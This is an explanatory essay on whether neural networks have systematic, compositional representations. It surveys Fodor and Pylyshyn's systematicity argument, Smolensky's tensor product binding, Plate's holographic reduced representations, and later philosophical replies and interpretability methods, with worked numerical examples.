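# Discovered and designed structure in neural networks: are learned concepts systematic?

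## What do systematicity and compositional representation mean?

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs by passing lists of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts that arithmetic until the outputs are good. Engineers choose the layers, the training data and the measure of success, but in an ordinary network they do not specify any concepts or rules for combining them. Researchers nonetheless find patterns in trained networks that look like concepts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case in which analysts found a component of a language model's internal numbers that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning that component up made the model mention the bridge repeatedly.

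Researchers disagree about whether such finds amount to a system of parts and rules. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a list of active concepts can leave out what a system is representing. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". In the summer of 2026, McCoy and colleagues argued that standard networks arrive at symbolic structure that nobody designed, while Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, argued that neural networks have still not met an objection from the 1980s. Both papers take their terms from that older debate.

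### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

The objection comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they distinguished several properties of language and thought, three of which matter here.

A representation is compositional when the meanings of its parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. "John loves Mary" means what it does because of its three words and their order. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that a word must make roughly the same contribution to every expression in which it occurs. Idioms break this rule. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help someone understand "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died. A part that makes its own contribution to the meaning of the whole is called a constituent.

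A system's abilities are systematic when the ability to represent or process one combination of parts brings with it the ability to do the same with rearrangements of those parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example was the pair "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". They compared native speakers, who can say both sentences if they can say either, with someone who has memorised an enormous phrase book. You can learn each phrase without the others, so that person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

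Productivity is the capacity to form and understand an unlimited number of expressions by finite means. It is an idealisation, since nobody utters more than finitely many sentences, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's opponents refused to grant it. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore relied heavily on systematicity, which needs only the everyday observation that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John".

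### The argument of 1988

Their target was connectionism, the project of modelling the mind as a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. The argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.
2. Structured representations explain this. If both thoughts consist of the same constituents, put together by the same rules, then a mind equipped for one is equipped for the other.
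3. Associative networks do not guarantee it. A network can contain a unit that stands for "John loves Mary" and lack one for "Mary loves John", because nothing relates the two units except whatever connections happen to run between them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where its states represent things. In their view, a network could at most be the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

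A small grammar shows how structure explains systematicity. Each sentence consists of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase. The noun phrases are "John" and "the girl", and the verb is "loves". This gives four sentences, including "John loves John", and anyone who has mastered the grammar knows all four. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that without structure, a mind's representations would be just a list, which could contain any collection of items. They call a mind with arbitrary gaps "punctate" and claim that no such minds exist, even among animals. A punctate creature could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but no amount of training would teach it to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

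This claim is about what a theory explains, not what networks can do. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language of exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table handles this language perfectly and is probably the most efficient way to build it. But if every mind that speaks the language has all four sentences, the table doesn't explain why, because it would have worked just as well with three. Fodor and Pylyshyn foresaw the reply that a builder could adopt a policy of adding a bRa unit wherever there is an aRb unit. They answered that a theory must also name a mechanism that enforces the policy.

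Critics have challenged each premise. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) cites experiments in which people rely on heuristics that depart from symbolic ideals. These results weaken the premise that thought is systematic as a description of everything people do, but they do little to undermine the core example, since nobody has found a speaker who understands only one of the two sentences about John and Mary.

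The premise about structured representations is more vulnerable. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can contrive a symbol system with gaps. For example, a system might have three names, a, b and c, and a three-place relation I. If its rules allow any name in any place, it can form every permutation. If they allow only a in the first place, it can form I(a,b,c) but not I(b,a,c), even though its representations have constituents. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's general conclusion that compositionality does not entail systematicity. Defenders of the 1988 argument can reply that the restrictive rule is more complicated, so structured systems are systematic by default, but that is weaker than a guarantee. Anyone studying trained networks therefore has to find out whether the rules for combining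 the parts treat John and Mary alike, as well as identify the parts.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single network with compositional abilities would not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that one could be built, but a training method that reliably produced those abilities would contradict them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's chief opponent, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, accepted the challenge and answered it with the tensor product representation, a designed vector code that ties each item to its position.

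### Behaviour and representation

Much of the later literature tests networks on new combinations of familiar words and treats a high score as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument, which was about representations. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) objects that this conflates behavioural and representational systematicity. Behavioural systematicity means giving correct outputs on new combinations of familiar parts. Representational systematicity means encoding the parts and their roles uniformly in internal states, and using those states to produce the output.

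Behaviour can look systematic without such states behind it when a test has an easier solution than its designers intended. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal psychology. An animal sees two red shapes and must choose between a pair of blue shapes and a pair with one red and one blue. Experimenters took success as evidence that the animal understood the relation "same", but later work showed that some animals were responding only to the amount of variety in each set. A network trained on nearly every combination can likewise pass a test of recombination by a simpler method than the one intended.

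The opposite case arises when a network forms good representations but its output does not reflect them. In a large system of chained components, one unsystematic component near the end can spoil what the earlier ones computed. Vegner and colleagues compare this with a child who understands that a hidden toy still exists but does not reach for it, out of distraction or lack of interest. They also describe an experiment that comes close to this case, in which Kobayashi and colleagues trained a network on a task built from recombinable hidden variables. The experimenters could read those variables from the network's internal states, yet it failed on combinations outside its training range. It succeeded only after they added another network that took the variables as explicit input. Under the definition above, the original network lacked representational systematicity because it encoded the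 parts but did not use them to handle the new combinations.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a system could not behave systematically on a watertight test without having systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues leave open the possibility that one could, and say that demonstrating it would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge. We have to examine a network's internal representations to tell whether they are systematic.

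### What analysts look for inside a network

The basic object of study is the activation, the list of numbers (a vector) that a network computes at one layer for one input. A feature is a direction or other pattern in activations that an analyst links to a concept. Researchers use the term loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, entries in a learned dictionary and parts of a circuit among the things they call features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a feature both to predict the concept and to causally influence behaviour connected with it.

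Analysts have two common ways of finding features. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a chosen concept, such as "plural noun", from activations, so it can find only concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The analyst supplies no concepts in advance, but labels each dictionary entry afterwards by examining the inputs that activate it most strongly.

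Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that a unit's label can have parts even if the unit has none. An engineer may label a unit "A&B", but the machine would run in exactly the same way under a different label. Researchers now usually test a label by intervention, editing the activations to see whether the output changes as the label predicts. A successful intervention shows that the pattern has an effect. To show that the pattern acts as a constituent, they would also need to show that it has the corresponding effect in other combinations.

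Behind most of this work stands the linear representation hypothesis. In the formulation of Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, an activation h encodes a set of concepts, each concept has its own vector, and the activation is their sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

McCoy and colleagues give a small example. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then the vector for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Some versions of the equation first multiply each vector by how strongly the concept is present. The equation holds only approximately in real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes a strong version of the claim, that linear features are the best description of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. The survey finds support for the weak version and substantial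 evidence against the strong one.

Each part of the sum contributes the same vector wherever it occurs. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" receive the same vector. One fix is to use separate vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". Fodor and Pylyshyn had already considered this idea and found two faults. First, if the two vectors are unrelated, a system can have one without the other, so systematicity is again an accident. Second, the fix fails for longer thoughts. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" both yield the set John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. Adding finer features to tell them apart ("agent of a loving of Mary") leads towards a separate primitive for nearly every sentence.

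### Designed and discovered structure

A database can illustrate the difference between designed and discovered structure. Suppose a designer sets up a table with two columns, "lover" and "beloved", and lets both accept any name from one list of people. The schema, which specifies the columns and permitted entries, guarantees that the table can hold both (John, Mary) and (Mary, John) before anyone enters a record. Now suppose an analyst receives thousands of unlabelled lines of text and notices that the first word is usually a person who loves and the last word is usually the person loved. The pattern may be real and useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the next line will follow it, or that names seen so far only at the end can also appear at the start.

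Designed structure here means parts and combination rules that a builder fixes before training. Discovered structure means parts or rules that an analyst identifies in a network after training. The case against counting discovered structure as compositional representation combines three objections that need separate answers.

One complaint is that the discovered structure is incomplete. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an analysis often identifies one causal pathway behind a behaviour and misses others. This may reflect only the method, since an incomplete description does not show that the network's structure is itself incomplete. Sometimes the analyst has also found only part of a larger structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes a network trained on multiplication in which the digits seemed to lie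 along separate directions, until a closer look showed them arranged as a pentagonal prism. Still, a partial inventory cannot establish systematicity, because systematicity is a claim about all the rearrangements.

The complaint of inconsistency can refer to the method or to the network. Sparse autoencoder training is sensitive to its random starting point and settings, so two runs on the same network can produce different dictionaries. This disagreement comes from the method, although it may also hint that the network has no single correct division into parts. The network itself would be inconsistent if it encoded Mary in one way as subject and in an unrelated way as object. That would violate the requirement that a constituent make the same contribution everywhere, and better tools would not fix it.

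Structure need not be designed to be systematic. No engineer designed the constituents of human thought, which is Fodor and Pylyshyn's central example of a systematic system. Design does, however, give a reason to expect that a system can represent combinations nobody has checked yet. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked how nature produces only systematic minds. The same question applies to a trained network, because something in its architecture, data or training would have to enable it to represent "Mary loves John" whenever it can represent "John loves Mary".

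## How does a designed vector code represent combinations?

A plain sum of word vectors does not record who does what to whom. If "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both sum to (1, 1) plus the vector for "chase".

Cognitive scientists call the task of matching each item to its place the "binding problem". It also arises outside language. Plate (1995) points out in *Holographic Reduced Representations* that adding up the features of a red circle and a blue triangle gives the same result as adding up those of a red triangle and a blue circle.

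Adding vectors is still a convenient way to store several items in one vector, if each item is first marked with its position. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed marking the positions by multiplication.

### Binding and unbinding

Smolensky treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "cats chase dogs", the filler of the subject role is cats and the filler of the object role is dogs. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. To bind them, the system multiplies each number in f by each number in r. The result is a matrix with one row for each number in the filler and one column for each number in the role. This matrix is the tensor product, f ⊗ r. The code for the whole structure is the sum of the matrices for its pairs:

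T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

Let the vector for subject be (1, 1) and the vector for object be (1, −1). The table lists each matrix's first row, then its second.

| | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject pair | cats ⊗ subject = (1, 1), (0, 0) | dogs ⊗ subject = (0, 0), (1, 1) |
| Object pair | dogs ⊗ object = (0, 0), (1, −1) | cats ⊗ object = (1, −1), (0, 0) |
| Sum | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, −1), (1, 1) |

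The two sentences now have different codes. To recover the subject, the system needs an "unbinding vector", here (1/2, 1/2), that picks out the subject role and cancels the object role. Multiplying it entry by entry with the subject vector and adding the products gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, while the same calculation with the object vector gives 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

The dot products of (1/2, 1/2) with the rows of the first matrix are 1 and 0, so the subject of "cats chase dogs" is (1, 0), the vector for cats. For the second matrix they are 0 and 1, so the subject of "dogs chase cats" is (0, 1), the vector for dogs. The vector (1/2, −1/2) recovers the objects in the same way.

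Smolensky proved that whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, each role j has an unbinding vector uⱼ such that rᵢ · uⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying T by uⱼ then leaves only fⱼ. If each role has only one filler, retrieval is therefore exact even though all the pairs share one matrix. For n roles to be independent, their vectors must be at least n numbers long.

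A system could avoid computing unbinding vectors by using the role vectors themselves. This returns the right filler, apart from a change of scale, if the role vectors are at right angles to each other, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. If they aren't, other fillers mix into the answer, which Smolensky calls intrusion. If the object vector were (1, 0) instead of (1, −1), for example, reading "cats chase dogs" with the subject vector (1, 1) would return (2, 1), which is two parts cats to one part dogs. The subject's proper unbinding vector, (0, 1), would still return cats alone.

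Some overlap between role vectors is unavoidable when there are more roles than dimensions. Smolensky analysed this case for strings of unlimited length, giving each position a random vector of length one. The average intrusion of one role into another shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions. By his formula, it is about 0.08 for 100 dimensions, so the total intrusion would equal the correct signal at about 13 pairs, or about 40 pairs with 1,000 dimensions. He describes the estimate as very conservative, because intrusions of opposite sign partly cancel. Retrieval gets gradually worse as the structure grows, whereas a bank of n separate registers stores n items perfectly but cannot store any more.

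Registers are a special case of the same code. If subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1), the columns of the matrix are the two word vectors. McCoy and colleagues give a similar example, in which A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, and the pair CA is the vector [3, 1]. Stretching and rotating the space turns these into numbers with no obvious pattern, but it preserves the geometric arrangement, and a network can easily undo the change. So the parts can be perfectly recoverable even when they aren't visible in any particular entry, which is one reason philosophers dispute whether they are real constituents.

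### Why it matters that the vectors are shared

Giving cats-as-subject and cats-as-object separate, unrelated vectors would mean learning far more vectors. For 10,000 words and 20 roles, a code that combines words and roles by multiplication needs 10,000 + 20 = 10,020 vectors, while a code with a separate vector for every pair needs 10,000 × 20 = 200,000.

A large network could store 200,000 vectors, but the number grows quickly once roles can nest, as in "subject of the clause that is the object of the main verb". Twenty roles yield 400 two-level roles, which require 4 million atoms. The multiplicative code still needs only 10,020 vectors because it builds each compound role from existing roles. Zhang and McCoy call the number of atoms that natural language would require "hopelessly large".

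Representing each combination as a separate atom also fails to guarantee systematicity, as Fodor and Pylyshyn objected. In a tensor product code, by contrast, the matrices for cats-as-subject, cats-as-object and dogs-as-subject together determine the matrix for dogs-as-object.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's other objection was that role-marked features mix up the clauses of a longer sentence. Smolensky's paper contains a small version of this problem. If roles are positions, adding the codes for the strings ab and cd gives the same total as adding the codes for ad and cb, because both pairs have a and c in first position and b and d in second.

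The system solves this by nesting. It builds a code for each clause, binds one to a role for "first clause" and the other to a role for "second clause", and adds the results. In "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", John is the agent of the first clause and Sally is the patient of the second. Each of these combined roles is a product of two existing vectors, so it doesn't require a new primitive.

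Shared role vectors also let one operation work on a structure regardless of its fillers. In the worked example, the subject and object vectors differ only in the sign of their second number, so reversing the signs in the second column of any sentence's matrix swaps its subject and object. For example, this changes the rows (1, 1), (1, −1) to (1, −1), (1, 1), which turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats".

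Smolensky proved similar results for more useful operations. One fixed linear transformation removes the top item from a stack by moving every other item up one role. Others extract the left or right branch of a tree, and two branches can be joined to make a larger tree. Some programming languages define the left branch of the empty list as the empty list itself, but leave the branches of every other atom undefined. Smolensky found that the transformation that extracts the left branch then needs an exception for that one filler.

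### Compressed codes

Tensor products require learning fewer vectors but produce very wide codes. If a word vector has 100 numbers and a role vector has 20, a simple sentence takes 2,000 numbers. A second level of nesting takes 40,000, and a third takes 800,000. Smolensky himself listed the code's "potentially prohibitive growth" among the method's limitations. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's estimate that five levels would require about ten million units, which he considered "not impossible but not terribly plausible either".

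Vector symbolic architectures are a family of codes that bind vectors by related operations, and most of them keep the result at a fixed width. Plate's version, the holographic reduced representation, compresses the tensor product by adding up its entries along diagonals that wrap around the edges of the matrix. For a role (c₀, c₁, c₂) and a filler (x₀, x₁, x₂), the bound vector has three numbers instead of nine:

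- c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂
- c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂
- c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

This operation is called circular convolution. Its result is the same size as its inputs, so a clause can serve as the filler of another clause without making the code longer. To unbind the filler, the system keeps the first number of the role vector in place, reverses the order of the rest, and convolves the new vector with the code. If the original vectors consist of suitably random numbers, the result is the filler plus noise.

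Because of this noise, the system also needs a clean-up memory. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes clean-up as replacing a noisy vector with the most similar one in a library of known vectors. The compressed code alone holds enough information to recognise an item among known candidates, but not to reconstruct it accurately.

Plate's simulation with 512-number vectors illustrates how noisy the results are. He encoded "Mark ate the fish" and asked for the agent. The answer's similarity to Mark was 0.62, against 0.47 for John and 0.41 for Paul, whose vectors resembled Mark's because they shared features such as being a person. He then made this sentence part of "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" and asked directly for the one who ate. Mark still came first, but narrowly, at 0.27 against 0.23 for Paul. Extracting the inner clause, cleaning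 it up and then asking for its agent was more reliable, but this takes an extra step and works only if the clean-up memory already contains the clause.

Plate also worked out how wide the vectors have to be. If a code must hold k pairs drawn from m known items, with a probability q of any error in reading them out, the width n is approximately

n = 4.5 (k + 0.7) ln(m / 30q⁴)

For three pairs, a vocabulary of 1,024 items and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, this comes to about 520 numbers. Ten pairs would need about 1,500, whereas three pairs with a vocabulary of about a million items would need only about 630. Capacity is therefore limited mainly by how much the system packs into one vector, and much less by the size of its vocabulary. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) reports experiments on several other codes of this family and likewise finds that the vocabulary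 can grow exponentially with the vector's width at the same accuracy.

Plate's theory predicts that the capacity of his code grows linearly with width. *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021) found this linear growth only after adding a step that adjusts the vectors. Plate's analysis assumes that the vectors are independent and that no item appears in more than one pair. The code still works when these assumptions fail, but it makes more errors.

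Compression can also lose the order in which two vectors were combined, which the full matrix preserves. Circular convolution gives the same result in either order, so the agent of an object can be confused with the object of an agent when a clause is nested inside another of the same kind. Plate suggests either using separate role vectors for different verbs, which removes most of the ambiguity, or using a variant of convolution in which order matters.

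Other members of the family use different arithmetic. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe one that works on strings of zeros and ones. To combine two strings, it shuffles one in a fixed way, then writes a 1 wherever the shuffled string differs from the other and a 0 elsewhere. Anyone who knows one of the original strings can recover the other exactly, but storing many pairs requires extremely long strings.

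Wattenberg and Viégas also describe a simpler method, in which each role has its own fixed matrix. The system multiplies each filler by the matrix for its role and adds the results, so a pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By. A tensor product code takes this form when a linear transformation reduces it to fewer dimensions. They note that the method resembles the attention layers that language models use to pass information between words, though whether trained models use such a code is an empirical question.

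### What the design guarantees

In a tensor product code, any filler can take any role. If the designer of the worked example later adds the word "birds" with the vector (3, 5), the code for "birds chase dogs" is (3, 3), (6, 4), and applying the existing unbinding vector (1/2, 1/2) returns (3, 5). The same readout works for every filler, so no one has to train a separate subject detector for birds. Compressed codes also let any filler take any role, within their capacity, provided that the new word is also added to the clean-up memory.

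The code can represent combinations, but it doesn't ensure that a network will form the right one. Some earlier stage has to identify the subject of the sentence and bind it to the subject role, and that stage could work when the subject is a cat but fail when it is a bird. The code also permits nonsense, since the multiplication can bind a verb to the subject role.

The design also does not ensure that later processing will follow the structure, although a purely linear readout is tightly constrained by it. For example, the codes for "cats chase mice" and "dogs chase birds" add up to the same total as those for "dogs chase mice" and "cats chase birds". Once a linear readout has learned its responses to three of these sentences, its response to the fourth is fixed. This is useful for regular cases but rules out exceptions. Such a readout could not learn the usual meanings of "kicked the ball",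 "moved the ball" and "moved the bucket" and also learn that "kicked the bucket" means died.

Smolensky treats this as a limit on what simple memories can store, and notes that networks will often need additional hidden units that respond to particular combinations. Those units make exceptions possible, but they also allow a network to ignore the structure. One unit could respond to the entire matrix for "cats chase dogs" as a single pattern, with no corresponding unit for "dogs chase cats". The input would still be systematic, but the network's behaviour might not be, so even a trained system built on such a code has to be tested.

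The designer also chooses the roles, and this choice affects what a network can easily learn. Smolensky discusses a model of the English past tense by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, which had to learn that "weed" becomes "weeded" while "buzz" becomes "buzzed". The ending depends on the last sound of the verb. If the roles are first sound, second sound and so on, the last sound occupies a different role in words of different lengths. Rumelhart and McClelland instead defined each sound's role by its neighbours, so that the last sound is always the one before the end of the word. But such roles cannot distinguish a string of three identical sounds from a string of four, because both contain the same set of neighbour pairings.

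The designer faces a similar choice when encoding sentences. If the roles are subject and object, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs are chased by cats" put the same animals in opposite roles, although they describe the same event. With roles for chaser and chased, the two sentences receive the same code, and a network that needs to distinguish them would have to store the difference in wording separately.

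## Can structure found after training count as a constituent?

In the worked example of a tensor product code, the matrix for "cats chase dogs" has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Unbinding recovers the vector for "cats", (1, 0), exactly. But that vector is not a row or column of the matrix, whereas the word "cats" is part of the written sentence.

In 1990 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* that this difference defeats Smolensky's answer to the 1988 argument. They were writing about a designed code whose parts were already known. In a trained network, an analyst also has to work out what the parts are, so the objection matters at least as much there.

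### Fodor and McLaughlin's objections

Fodor and McLaughlin, quoted in Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997), count one expression as a classical constituent of another only if the first occurs whenever the second does. Writing "Jack loves Jill" requires writing "Jack", and a computer that stores the sentence as a string of characters has to store the characters of "Jack". Smolensky's vectors fail this test. As Guarini notes in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (1996), the vector for a word might occur inside the vector for a sentence, but only by accident.

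In a string-based system, a rule that turns "Jack loves Jill" into "someone loves Jill" finds the characters of "Jack" and replaces them. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that if the code doesn't contain "Jack", then "Jack" can't affect what happens next, and no process can respond to the structure of the sentence. They accuse Smolensky of confusing a representation that has parts with one that merely represents something with parts. A library's catalogue number, for instance, can represent a book with twelve chapters without having any chapters itself.

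They also object that a vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in endlessly many ways. The sentence "Jack loves Jill" divides into three words, but nothing in a vector's list of numbers marks where one part stops and the next begins.

Fodor and McLaughlin's last objection would stand even if Smolensky could answer the others. They grant that he could wire a network that can represent aRb exactly when it can represent bRa. But he could use the same architecture to wire a network that can represent aRb exactly when it can represent zSq, or *The Last of the Mohicans*. In their view systematicity is a law of psychology, so a theory has to explain why minds must be systematic, not just show that a network could be.

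### Parts that are recoverable but not present

The philosopher Tim van Gelder replied to the 1988 argument in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), before Fodor and McLaughlin's paper appeared. He developed the reply in a 1990 article. He distinguishes two ways of building a complex expression. Concatenative compositionality keeps the parts intact inside the whole, as a written sentence contains its words. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for recovering them.

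Van Gelder's example is Kurt Gödel's method of assigning a number to every logical formula. If the negation sign is 3 and the letter P is 5, the formula "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone can recover 3 and 5 by counting how many times 2 and 3 divide 1944. Yet the numeral "1944" contains neither a 3 nor a 5. Van Gelder points out that every printed 5 has a flat top and nothing in 1944 does. He sums up the connectionist position with the slogan "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

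The tensor product code gives a reason to doubt that literal presence matters. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the columns of the matrix are the two word vectors, so both words are present in Fodor and McLaughlin's sense. With the roles (1, 1) and (1, −1), neither word is present in that sense. But the next layer of the network computes weighted sums of its inputs, and it can pick out the subject with the weights (1/2, 1/2) as directly as it could with the weights (1, 0). If its weights change to match the new roles, the network gives the same output as before for every sentence. A defender of the classical definition can still point out that the units' activity differs physically between the two networks, but that difference doesn't affect whether the subject of the sentence influences the output.

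Van Gelder's definition has a gap when applied to trained networks, because it doesn't specify whether the analyst or the network carries out the procedures. An analyst could write a program that splits an activation into parts and rebuilds it from them, even if the network never uses those parts. Fodor and McLaughlin's question about causes is then better put as whether anything in the network responds to the parts. Van Gelder admitted that connectionists had "scarcely begun" to build processes that do. He thought the best argument for the classical view was that such processes might prove unworkable on the scale of human thought.

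### Chalmers's experiment

In an experiment published in 1990 and summarised in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), Chalmers tested whether a network could operate on such a code without first unpacking it into words and then applying an ordinary symbolic rule. Someone could fairly call a network that worked that way a classical system.

The task was to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". With five choices each for subject, verb and object, there were 125 sentences of each kind. Chalmers first trained an encoder, Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory. It takes three items, each a vector of 13 numbers, passes the 39 numbers through a layer of 13 units and is trained to reproduce the original 39 as output. When it succeeds, the 13 numbers in the middle layer encode all three items. This code can then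 serve as one of the three items in another round, so the encoder can compress a phrase and then the sentence containing it. After training, it could encode and decode all 250 sentences.

Chalmers then trained a second network to convert the 13-number code of an active sentence directly into the 13-number code of its passive, using 75 randomly chosen pairs, and tested it on the other 50. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence. The reverse task, from passive to active, also gave 100% accuracy. Chalmers argues that if the network had only memorised its 75 training pairs, it should have done no better than chance on the rest.

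This is good evidence that a network can respond to structure in a code without first extracting the words, but weaker evidence of systematicity. Each name was the subject of 25 of the 125 active sentences, so a random selection of 75 almost certainly included every name in every position. The network never had to handle a name as subject after meeting it only as object. The encoder had also trained on all the sentences, including the test sentences. According to *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, it generalised poorly when it trained on only a sample of them. That paper attributes the problem to the way Chalmers represented individual words and reports perfect generalisation with a different representation. Chalmers says that the experiment is not a model of learning, since people can form a passive without first hearing more than half of all possible sentences.

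Even with these limits, the experiment shifts the burden of proof. Aydede observes that Fodor and McLaughlin never really argue that a part must be literally present to have effects. They treat it as obvious because it is hard to see how else a process could respond to structure. Chalmers's second network is a small example of a process that responds to structure without the parts being literally present. Aydede doesn't think it settles the matter for human thought, and leaves open whether such processes could do everything that structured thinking requires.

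### Do networks replace, implement or approximate symbols?

Even if a network responds to the structure of its inputs, it remains an open question whether symbols belong in an explanation of what it does. On an eliminative view, they don't, because the weights and activations explain everything and terms such as "subject" are at best convenient for observers. On the implementational view, which Fodor and Pylyshyn left open to connectionists, the network runs a symbol system as a chip runs a program. Smolensky rejects both views. He thinks symbolic rules describe real patterns in what a network does, but only approximately. This position is sometimes called limitivism, because the symbolic description becomes exact only in an idealised limit, as Newtonian mechanics does in the limit of low speeds.

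Guarini explains how approximation differs from implementation. A network implements a symbolic account only if the account specifies every step of the computation completely and precisely. A Pascal program meets this standard on a computer that works properly, so the machine code is not needed to predict its results. Smolensky's networks have what he calls a split-level architecture, in which meanings belong to patterns across many units but exact rules apply only to individual units. An account in terms of patterns such as "Jack as subject" therefore cannot predict all of a network's behaviour, even if every unit works perfectly.

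Fodor and McLaughlin objected that chemistry remains a legitimate science even if quantum mechanics is more precise. Guarini answers that they have mistaken the kind of imprecision involved. A symbolic description of a split-level network is incomplete even when the hardware is flawless, whereas a classical program can go wrong when the hardware overheats but fully describes what happens when the hardware works perfectly.

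Chalmers also argues against the implementational view in a different way. Everyone accepts that a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and that a Turing machine can handle compositional meaning. But Fodor and Pylyshyn never explain why their detailed argument against networks doesn't apply to those that implement Turing machines. As it stands, the argument would wrongly rule out those networks too. Chalmers compares this to someone who claims to prove that life can't arise on any planet and, when reminded of the Earth, replies that she meant every other planet. He traces the mistake to their main example, a network with one unit per concept, in which concepts can't move around and combine. Some of Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders say the argument instead rests on the premise that only classical constituents can support compositional meaning. Chalmers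 replies that this assumes what they needed to prove.

Aydede draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same models. Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a classical system by two conditions: its representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics, and its operations are causally sensitive to that syntax. Neither condition requires the parts to be physically present. Aydede therefore concludes that if the networks of Smolensky and Chalmers meet both conditions, they are languages of thought of a new and interesting kind. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* also holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument fails, but that the supposed counterexamples do not refute its conclusion.

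Much of this disagreement is over which side can claim the models as support, and we don't need to settle it to decide whether discovered parts are constituents. How much a symbolic description leaves out matters more. McCoy and colleagues found that they could replace a network's activations with the output of a tensor product equation and leave its behaviour largely unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with an eliminative view, but it is compatible with both implementation and close approximation. If the remaining errors are scattered at random, they would do little harm to systematicity. But they could fall mainly on particular combinations, such as sentences with Mary as subject. The description would then be accurate on average but wrong about systematicity, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

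### Must systematicity be guaranteed?

Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for necessity is the hardest of their objections to meet. The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley doubted that any connectionist system of the time would do better against it than Smolensky's.

Guarini replies that the objection wrongly targets connectionist architecture in general, which is too broad a category to guarantee anything. In the more specific tensor product architecture, any filler can take any role, so a system that can represent aRb can also represent bRa.

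This answer works for a designed code but not for an ordinary trained network. Such a network multiplies fillers by roles only if it learns to, and its architecture would allow it to learn something else.

Chalmers gives a more useful reply. He grants that a network wired differently might not be systematic, but says the same is true of a human brain, and nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. He thinks the relevant test is what happens when the same kind of system develops under different conditions. He asks connectionists to identify a property that makes any network with it systematic, and to explain why development would produce that property across a reasonable range of starting points and environments. In 1993 he thought they had done the first but not the second, because psychologists understood so little about development.

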